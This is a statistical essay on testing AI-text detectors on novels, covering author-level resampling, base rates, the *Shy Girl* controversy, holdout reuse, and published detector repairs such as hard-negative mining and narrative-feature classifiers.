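A bootstrap that resampled single passages instead of authors would ignore the correlation between passages by the same author and usually give too narrow an interval. The effect can be large. Originality.ai had 16 false positives on fiction, but Epoch AI's table doesn't show how they were distributed among the 33 authors. Sixteen authors might have been flagged once each, or three authors might have been flagged on all five of their passages and a fourth author once. The false positive rate is 9.7% in both cases, but resampling authors gives an interval of about 6% to 13% in the first case and 0.6% to 21% in the second.

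How false positives are spread across authors also affects the comparison between detectors. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question when both have answered the same questions, and a researcher can compare detectors author by author in the same way. If Originality.ai and Pangram were equally good on fiction and disagreed about 16 human authors, Originality.ai would wrongly flag all 16 by chance once in 65,536 tests. If they disagreed about only four, it would wrongly flag all four once in 16 tests, so that result would be weak evidence that Pangram is better. The project's published data would show which number is closer to the truth.

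If a detector made no errors, every bootstrap sample also has none and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, so the upper bound described above is the right tool. The bootstrap interval is also too narrow when there are few authors. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for clustered standard errors, a related method that uses a formula instead of resampling. With 11 to 20 groups, significance tests that should give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. For grouped questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favours a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate.

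Researchers also have to decide which groups to resample. *StoryScope* resampled whole writing prompts, each with one human story and five machine stories on the same premise. It found that adding style features to plot and character features raised the detector's F1 by 2.8 points, with an interval of 2.1 to 3.5. Resampling prompts accounts for the similarity of stories on the same premise, but not for the similarity of stories by the same writer, if some writers contributed several. Resampling by writer would account for that.

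Machine texts can be alike too. The three imitations of each author drew on the same five samples, and the misses also clustered by model, although Epoch AI argues that its miss rates avoid the problem because a model generated each text separately. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Gemini, four by Claude and five by GPT-5.5. Its 25% miss rate is therefore an average over models that differ widely, and these three are a small sample of the models people may use.

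### A single author

Suppose a detector catches 86 of 100 machine rewrites of excerpts from one unseen novel, which matches one of the results on the new Christie. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval of about 78% to 91%. This interval estimates only the share the detector would catch if the researcher took many more excerpts from the same novel and had the same generator rewrite them.

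A test on one author can't give a valid confidence interval for recall across authors, because estimating how much authors differ requires at least two of them. The formulas still return a number, which could mislead a researcher who tests one novel into reporting no uncertainty about recall across all novelists. The bootstrap draws the same author every time, so its interval has no width. Miller's clustered standard error is practically zero, because it depends on how far each group's average is from the overall average, and with one group the two are the same.

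A report of a test on one author should give the recall and its interval for that novel, and state that the test had one author. Miller suggests printing the number of groups beside the number of questions in every table of results. For a detector, this means writing "86% (100 excerpts, 1 author)". Readers can then see that a result from 8,029 excerpts may come from only 45 books.

### Two detectors with the same average

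An average false positive rate doesn't show how a detector's errors are distributed across authors. If Detector A flags a random 1% of each author's pages, and Detector B flags every page by one author in a hundred and none by anyone else, both have an average false positive rate of 1%.

If a publisher cuts each novel into 400 excerpts, Detector A flags about four excerpts of every human novel. The publisher could clear practically all human authors by treating a book as suspect only if the detector flags at least 20 excerpts. No such threshold helps with Detector B, which flags all 400 excerpts by one human author in a hundred. It would also flag her next book, even if she moved to another publisher that used the same detector.

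An ordinary test can easily make Detector B look better. In a test with 33 authors and 100 excerpts from each, Detector A would flag about 33 of the 3,300 excerpts. Detector B would flag none if the sample included none of the 1% of authors whose work it flags, which has a 72% chance of happening (0.99^33). The publisher would then choose Detector B for its perfect score. The test would need 299 authors to have a 95% chance of including at least one whose work Detector B flags.

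The blogger who scanned 45 books calculated that, at Pangram's advertised false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, a writer as prolific as Stephen King could expect about three flagged segments in a career. That would be true if Pangram's errors were spread evenly across authors, like Detector A's. If they resembled Detector B's, nearly every writer would have no flagged segments and one in 10,000 would have all their segments flagged. A test report should therefore include the false positive rate for each author, or at least the worst author's rate and the share of authors with any errors.

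### Judging one suspect book

Suppose a detector with a 1% false positive rate flags 300 of the 400 excerpts in a submitted novel. This does not prove that AI wrote the novel, because a detector that misjudges the author's style would give the same result. The relevant figure is the share of human authors whose novels the detector would flag this heavily, which is one in a hundred for a detector like B.

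As in the earlier example of 1,000 manuscripts, the share of accusations that are false also depends on the base rate, the share of submitted novels that a machine wrote. The table shows the share of flagged novels that would be human-written if the detector caught 95% of the machine-written ones.

| Human authors whom the detector misjudges | 2% of novels are machine-written | 20% of novels are machine-written |
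|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 34% | 4% |
| 9% | 82% | 27% |

The bottom row uses a 9% error rate, which is still possible after a perfect score on 33 authors. If few of the novels it checks are AI-written, a detector that made no errors in Epoch AI's fiction test could, in the worst case, be wrong about four out of five of the novels it flags.

*Scanning for Pangram errors* confuses these two quantities. It describes a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 as the chance that a person wrote a flagged text. Suppose machines wrote 1,000 of a million segments, and Pangram flags 950 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 999,000 human segments, so people wrote nearly one in ten of the flagged segments. The blogger's reading would be about right only if machines had written half of the segments.

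The base rate of machine-written novels is hard to measure, because researchers usually estimate it with a detector. In *StoryScope*, Pangram flagged nearly 20% of the self-published Amazon novels. If it caught 95% of machine-written novels and misjudged 9% of human authors, the true share would be about 13%, and people would have written about two in five of the flagged books. If the false positive rate were instead 0.1%, the true share would be 21%, and people would have written almost none of the flagged books. The 41% rise in flagged novels within a year favours the lower false positive rate, since human novelists are unlikely to have changed their style so much in that time.

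The editor can learn more about a particular book by running the detector on other writing by the same author, preferably unpublished work from before late 2022. If the detector flags 150 of 200 excerpts from a manuscript the author wrote in 2019, it misjudges her style, and its result on the new novel is worthless. If it flags none of them, the 300 flags are much less likely to come from misjudging her style, although she may have changed her style or genre. Many excerpts by one author are useful here because the question is only about her.

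### *Shy Girl*

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Hachette released it in Britain that November and planned an American edition from its Orbit imprint for spring 2026. Readers had complained for months that the prose seemed machine-written. In January 2026 Max Spero, the founder of Pangram, ran the full text through his company's detector, which rated it 78% AI-generated. He said he was very confident that the book was largely AI-generated or very heavily AI-assisted.

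The New York Times did its own analysis of *Shy Girl* with several detection tools and found gaps in logic, too many melodramatic adjectives and an overuse of groups of three (The Week, *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*). In March, shortly after the newspaper approached Hachette with its evidence, the publisher cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one. Hachette said it decided after a lengthy analysis. It cited its commitment to protecting "original creative expression and storytelling" (Publishers Weekly, 2026).

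Ballard denied using AI. She told the Times that her writing was original and that a friend who edited the book had used AI without her knowledge. "My name is ruined for something I didn't even personally do," she said. She also said she was pursuing legal action.

The 78% is a share of the text, not the probability that a machine wrote the book. Scattered errors could not produce such a high share, so either the text contains a great deal of machine writing or Pangram consistently misclassifies Ballard's style. Spero tested the book because readers suspected machine writing, so the first explanation is more likely than it would be for a manuscript picked at random. The readers' suspicions are not entirely independent of one another, since later readers may have known of the earlier accusations.

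Ballard's account and Pangram's result could both be true if an editor rewrote the novel with a language model, because a detector can't identify who added the words. Scoring her manuscript from before the edit would be a partial check. If the manuscript scored as human and the published version did not, the machine writing was added during revision, but the scores would not show whether Ballard or her editor added it.

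The blogger Audrey Hinson found that Pangram's report relied on a copy from a pirate e-book site, so the result strictly applies to that copy and not to the edition Hachette was selling.

Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, told Publishers Weekly that accusations of AI use are very hard to prove and that authors who did not use it will inevitably be accused. She asked how those authors could prove their writing was human. The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* advises publishers never to cancel a contract or pull a book because of a detector alone. The Guild considers doing so a material breach of contract, and it also wants publishers to disclose their methods and give the author a full opportunity to respond.

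The Guild tested five detectors on ten of its own articles from 2022 or earlier. Pangram scored all ten as 0% AI, while Sidekicker.ai scored them between 71% and 100%. These results show that Sidekicker.ai is unsafe for this kind of writing, but ten articles from one organisation are far too few to show that Pangram is safe for novelists. Even if ten unrelated writers had written them, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on Pangram's false positive rate at 30%.

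A chance to respond may not help an author much. Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, describes a writer whose agent dropped her in November 2026 after a British publisher ran her manuscript through Pangram. She produced 11 drafts, character notes and plot plans, but they did not remove the suspicion. Friedman argues that such documents prove less than authors hope, because a writer can use AI at every stage of revision. Researchers who want to certify a recent novel as human-written for a test set face the same problem. Dated drafts are good evidence only if they predate late 2022.

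## Changing a detector after it fails on unseen novels

Suppose a detector flags 30% of the pages by five novelists who were not in its training data. The researcher reads those pages, notices that three of the writers use long, formal sentences, adds similar human prose to the training set and retrains. The rate for the five novelists drops to 4%. That 4% does not estimate the rate for unseen authors, because the researcher chose the change by looking at these five. A change that helps only with these novelists can lower their rate as much as one that helps with every formal writer.

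The five novels can still go into training or guide further changes, but any claim about unseen authors now needs other novels.

### How small decisions fit a detector to its test set

Many small decisions based on test results can also inflate a detector's test score, even if each one seems harmless. For example, a researcher might have a test set of 400 excerpts, half of them machine-written, and 100 rules that label excerpts by coin flip. By chance, each rule's accuracy on these excerpts is typically about two points above or below 50%. The researcher reverses every rule that scored below 50% and combines all 100 by majority vote. Each rule now scores about 52% on the test set, and the majority vote scores about 65%, but it would score 50% on new novels.

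Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain that a score on held-back data is a valid estimate only if the detector is independent of that data, and that every decision based on an earlier score weakens that independence. A standard correction for multiple tests is enough if a researcher lists twenty detectors in advance and tests them all, but it does not apply when each detector depends on how the last one scored.

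### Development authors, sealed authors and a log

The remedy is to divide the unseen authors into a development group and a sealed group. The researcher can read the development group's flagged pages and compare its authors' error rates at any time, but doesn't use the sealed group until a version of the detector is finished. The researcher logs each use of the sealed group, with the date, the detector's version and exactly what they saw.

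The risk of retesting a revised detector on the same novels depends on what the researcher learns from each test as well as on the number of tests. Suppose a publisher seals manuscripts by 100 human novelists, and a detector passes if it misjudges none of them. A detector that misjudges 5% of novelists would pass by luck about 0.6% of the time (0.95^100). If the researcher learns only that a detector failed, nothing else about the sealed novels can influence the next version. After five attempts, the chance that any detector with that 5% error rate has passed by luck is then at most five times 0.6%, or 3%. This limit does not hold if the researcher reads the flagged pages after each failure.

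Dwork and colleagues prove a more general rule: if all the answers so far fit into k yes-or-no bits, the chance that a result is a fluke grows by a factor of at most 2^k. Four yes-or-no answers therefore multiply it by up to 16. A list of verdicts on 400 excerpts takes 400 bits, which makes the limit too large to be useful. The rule holds however the data arose, so it covers excerpts that resemble one another, as long as the researcher calculated the original 0.6% by counting authors rather than excerpts.

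### A holdout that answers more than once

When a researcher testing a detector needs a number instead of a pass or fail, they can use Thresholdout, an algorithm Dwork and colleagues designed.

1. The researcher submits a detector and its score on the development set.
2. The program calculates the score on the sealed set and compares the two, adding a little random noise to the comparison.
3. If the gap is within a fixed tolerance, the program returns the development score, so the researcher learns only that the two roughly agree.
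4. If the gap is larger, the program returns the sealed score with some noise added, and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

In the original version, the first score comes from the training set, but the proof also holds with any other estimate in its place. Being able to replace the training score helps with novels, because a detector usually scores much higher on its training authors than on new ones, and each large gap would use up some of the budget.

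With a tolerance of 10 points, Thresholdout would have shown that the coin-flip vote does no better than chance. Each single rule scores close to 50% on both sets, so the program almost always returns the development score, and the researcher decides which rules to reverse from the development set alone. The finished vote scores about 65% on the development set and about 50% on the sealed set. That gap exceeds the tolerance, so the program returns a figure near 50%.

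The proof is much harder to use than the algorithm because it assumes independent examples, and excerpts from one novel are not independent. By the paper's formula, answering 100 questions to within 10 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of five, also takes about seven million such examples. That is the worst case, so the method may work well with far fewer, but a publisher with 100 novelists can't rely on the guarantee. For novels, a sealed set that returns only a pass or a fail is more practical.

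### Training on more authors and sources

The simplest fix is to train on more writers. With 200 novelists instead of four, each writer's favorite words appear in only a tiny share of the human texts, so the detector has to rely more on differences from AI text that many writers share. McGlinchey and Barclay's gain from training on six Christie novels instead of three fits this explanation.

Adding text from the same sources eventually stops helping. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* describes training on increasingly large random samples. Performance levelled off at about 400,000 texts, and accuracy did not rise above 98% even with a million.

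Hao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rewrite*, trained detectors on two corpora with the same number of texts. Their own corpus had 21 kinds of writing and 200 different prompts. The other came from MAGE, a benchmark with seven kinds of writing and 27 generators. They tested both detectors on M4, the corpus on which BERT and RoBERTa made such different errors. The AUROC was 0.66 after training on their own corpus and 0.50, no better than chance, after training on MAGE. This suggests that variety in the kind of writing matters more than variety in generators, but the prompts differed too, and their corpus includes Wikipedia articles and arXiv abstracts, from two sites that are also among M4's human sources.

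### Retraining on the human texts it flagged

Most training examples barely change a detector. Under the logistic regression rule given earlier, a human page that scores 0.01 changes the weights about a ninetieth as much as one that scores 0.90. Neural networks have a similar problem, and Pangram's researchers found that theirs stopped improving before it had gone through the training data once. To fix this, they searched for human texts that the detector mistook for AI writing and trained on those, a method called hard-negative mining.

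The researchers started with a detector trained on about 360,000 texts and ran it on some 24 million human documents. From the false positives, they sampled up to 10,000 for each kind of writing. Language models wrote a "mirror" of each one, using prompts the company had inferred. The researchers added the false positives and their mirrors to the training set, retrained the detector, and repeated the process until it stopped improving.

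Without the mirrors, a detector retrained on flagged pages about sea voyages could learn that "ship" indicates a human author. The researchers did not test mining without mirrors, so their results don't show how much the pairing contributed.

On a holdout of about four million human texts, mining reduced the false positive rate from 0.85% to 0.01% for books and from 1.51% to 0.02% for creative writing. The result for books probably overstates the gain for a new novelist, because the report does not describe grouping the holdout by book or author. The pool contained seven million book examples, while Project Gutenberg, the source of the books in the company's benchmark, has fewer than 100,000 titles. If the pool came from there too, the detector could have trained on a flagged page of a novel and then been tested on other pages of it.

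Email is better evidence, because the researchers left it out of training completely. The false positive rate on emails from the energy company Enron was 6.6% before mining. The report gives the rate after mining as 0.00% in one place and 0.8% in another. Even the higher figure is about an eightfold reduction.

The researchers also used the holdout to evaluate the detector after every round. With four million texts, this reuse probably did little harm. But a publisher that mined its own archive and checked each round against the same 20 novelists would soon fit the detector to those 20. It would need three separate groups of authors, one each for mining, development and the sealed test.

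*Third-Party Pangram Evaluations* (Akinode, 2025), a post on Pangram's website, presents outside studies, including Jabarian and Imas's, as confirmation of the company's internal testing. Those studies compare the finished product with other detectors, so they don't measure how much mining improved it.

### Changing the training objective

Thorat and Caines (2025), in *DACTYL*, changed the training objective, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The usual objective, cross-entropy, measures the error on each text separately. Theirs pairs machine texts with human texts and penalises every pair in which the machine text does not score higher by a clear margin.

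The new objective also gives more weight to pairs with larger penalties. Suppose a machine text has a raw score of 0.8, three human texts have raw scores of 1.0, 0.2 and −1.0, and the machine text is required to outscore each human text by at least 1. It falls short by 1.2, 0.4 and zero, and squaring these shortfalls gives penalties of 1.44, 0.16 and zero. A plain average would give each pair a third of the weight. With its tuning constant set to 1, the new objective gives 66% to the pair containing the highest-scoring human text, which is the human text most at risk of a false accusation. It similarly emphasizes the machine texts that score lowest.

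Thorat and Caines trained five networks with each objective on a corpus of tweets, reviews, abstracts, news, student essays and Reddit stories. They then chose two detectors to test on essays from outside the corpus. Learners of English wrote the human essays, and the machine essays came from a separate dataset whose makers had disguised them by paraphrasing and swapping words.

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector trained with cross-entropy wrongly flagged 0.09% of the human essays in its own corpus and 91% of those from outside it. The detector trained on pairs flagged 1.8% and 5.9%. When each detector used the threshold that gave its lowest false positive rate on the outside essays, the cross-entropy detector had a macro-F1 of 40.20 and the pair-trained detector had 90.76, a gap of 50.56 points. Choosing thresholds this way uses the test set, but that hardly matters here because the gap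 was between 49 and 53 points under all five threshold rules tested.

The bigger problem is that the two detectors were different networks, the first ModernBERT, with 149 million weights, and the second DeBERTa, with 434 million. The next table compares the objectives within each network. The measure is a partial AUROC from 0 to 100 that counts only thresholds with a false positive rate of at most 30% and a recall of at least 40%.

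| Network | Cross-entropy | Pair objective |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| TinyBERT | 16.4 | 19.2 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 39.4 | 30.8 |
| ModernBERT | 27.3 | 49.6 |
| DeBERTa | 59.6 | 88.9 |

The pair objective did better in four of the five networks, and by a wide margin in the two most recent designs. But switching from ModernBERT to DeBERTa while keeping cross-entropy raised the score by 32 points, and then switching to the pair objective raised it by another 29. The mix of training text also differed between the two objectives. The corpus had four human texts for every machine text, but the pair objective drew equal numbers of each.

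The improvement did not extend to every outside corpus. On MAGE and on AuTexTification, a set of reviews and news, no detector scored above 7.2 with either objective. Thorat and Caines suggest that their machine texts may be the reason. The generators were usually given human examples first, so detectors trained on their output may not recognise text generated from a plain instruction.

### Training a model to rewrite

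Hao and colleagues started from an earlier finding that language models change human text more than machine text when asked to improve it. The amount of change is the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the longer version. A detector can flag text as machine-written when the model leaves it nearly unchanged, but the best cut-off differs between kinds of writing.

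Learning2Rewrite widens the difference between how much a model changes human text and how much it changes machine text. It uses a Llama-3 model trained to alter human text as much as possible and to copy machine text unchanged. Training updated the model only on texts that fell on the wrong side of a boundary, because without that limit it began to produce rambling rewrites of everything. After training, its rewrites differed from human originals by 0.30 on average and from machine originals by 0.14.

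Hao and colleagues' corpus has 200 human paragraphs of each of 21 kinds of writing, and four machine versions of every paragraph. They used 70% for training and 30% for testing, and every kind appeared in both parts, so none of the 21 was an unseen test. They don't describe keeping each paragraph and its machine versions in the same part. The outside test was M4.

| Detector | AUROC on the 21 kinds | AUROC on M4 |
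|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 trained to classify text directly | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3 rewriting, without special training | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Learning2Rewrite | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Learning2Rewrite with a quarter of the trained weights | 0.83 | 0.74 |

An AUROC of 0.14 is far worse than chance. The direct classifier had learned features that separate human and machine text in M4 quite well, but it usually scored the human texts higher. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.86.

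The full version of Learning2Rewrite did worse on M4 than a model with no special training, and only the smaller version did better. Hao and colleagues report no other outside corpus on which they could have chosen its size, so the 0.74 is a development score, and a fresh corpus might give a lower one. The score is also modest compared with the AUROC of 0.944 that the best detector by Mady and colleagues, trained on other data, reached on English texts from M4, though perhaps not on the same sample.

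Learning2Rewrite is also slow. One rewrite of a 120-word text took 13.5 seconds, so 400 such excerpts from a novel would take an hour and a half.

### Leaving style out

The most radical change is to ignore verbal style and detect AI fiction from how the story is told, as *StoryScope* sets out to do. The researchers, from the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind, argue that each new model can lose the verbal habits of the last and that an editor can remove them, while changing a story's structure means rewriting it.

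The dataset starts with 10,272 human short stories from anthologies in Books3, a large collection of books. A language model reduced each story to a writing prompt, and five models from different companies each wrote a story from every prompt, apart from a few refusals. Including the human stories, the dataset has 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words.

The researchers set aside 100 prompts for finding useful features. A language model summarised the plot, characters, setting and other elements of the six stories for each prompt, compared them, and proposed multiple-choice questions whose answers might tell the writers apart. Merging duplicates left 304 questions, such as how often the story jumps in time. The researchers removed 47 that depended on style. Another model then answered the questions for every story, and the researchers trained a classifier made of decision trees on the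 answers.

Some of the differences were large. Narrators commented openly on the theme in 77% of the machine stories and 52% of the human ones. 79% of machine stories had no subplots, compared with 57% of human stories. Machine stories expressed emotion mainly through bodily sensations, such as a tightening chest, in 81% of cases, compared with 38% for human stories.

| Input to the classifier | Macro-F1 |
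|---|---|
| 30 most reliable narrative features | 84.8% |
| 257 narrative features | 93.2% |
| Narrative and style features | 96.0% |
| Counts of words and word pairs | 99.7% |
| The text itself (ModernBERT) | 99.9% |

The narrative classifier has a high false positive rate despite its score of 93.2%. The test set has five machine stories for every human one, and the published balanced accuracy and F1 for human stories imply that the classifier flagged about 11% of the human stories as machine-written. A magazine that used it to screen 1,000 human stories would wrongly flag about 110 of them.

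Length does not explain the result, since the score was still 93.2% on a subset with matched lengths. The score also fell only from 95.5% to 93.9% after light editing, in which the researchers had Gemini remove clichés and overwritten passages from 278 of its own stories. They report no such test for ModernBERT, so it is still unknown whether a detector that uses narrative features withstands editing better than one that reads the text itself.

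The split keeps each human story and its five machine counterparts together, which prevents pair leakage, but it does not group stories by author. The paper's check for memorised texts mentions "Poe, Doyle, Wilde, and Dickens stories", so the corpus probably has several stories by some writers. About 14% of the prompts went into the test set. If a writer has two stories in the corpus and one is in the test set, there is about an 86% chance that the other was available for training. If the writer has ten stories, at least one of the others almost certainly was.

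Both the 93.2% and the 99.9% may therefore be too high for unseen authors. Familiar writers help the text classifier more, because it can learn their vocabulary. It may also use traces of the book files, which are present only in the human half of the data. Narrative habits can be particular to an author too, since a writer who likes flashbacks probably uses them in many stories. The gap between the two scores could shrink or grow with new authors, so it doesn't show how much a detector's score drops when it ignores style.

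The researchers released the narrative features for every story, so anyone who can match the stories to their authors could easily repeat the narrative test with whole authors held out. Repeating the ModernBERT test would also require the human stories, which the researchers withheld for copyright reasons.

### Which repairs have faced unseen authors

| Repair | Most demanding test | Were the authors unseen? |
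|---|---|---|
| More novels | A new novel by Christie | No |
| More kinds of writing | M4 | Probably most of them, but none were novelists |
| Hard-negative mining with mirrors | Enron email | Yes, but they were not novelists |
| Mirrors alone | None | No test |
| Pair objective | Essays by learners of English | Almost certainly, but they were students |
| Learning2Rewrite | M4 | Probably most of them, but none were novelists |
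| Narrative features | Short stories on new prompts | Probably not all |

None of these studies tested a repair on novelists who were clearly held out. Hard-negative mining has the most encouraging result on new writers, but its result on novels comes from a holdout that may share books with the training data. A publisher should therefore try each repair separately on its development authors, starting with training on more authors because that needs no new method. It should use the sealed set only to test the version it intends to use.
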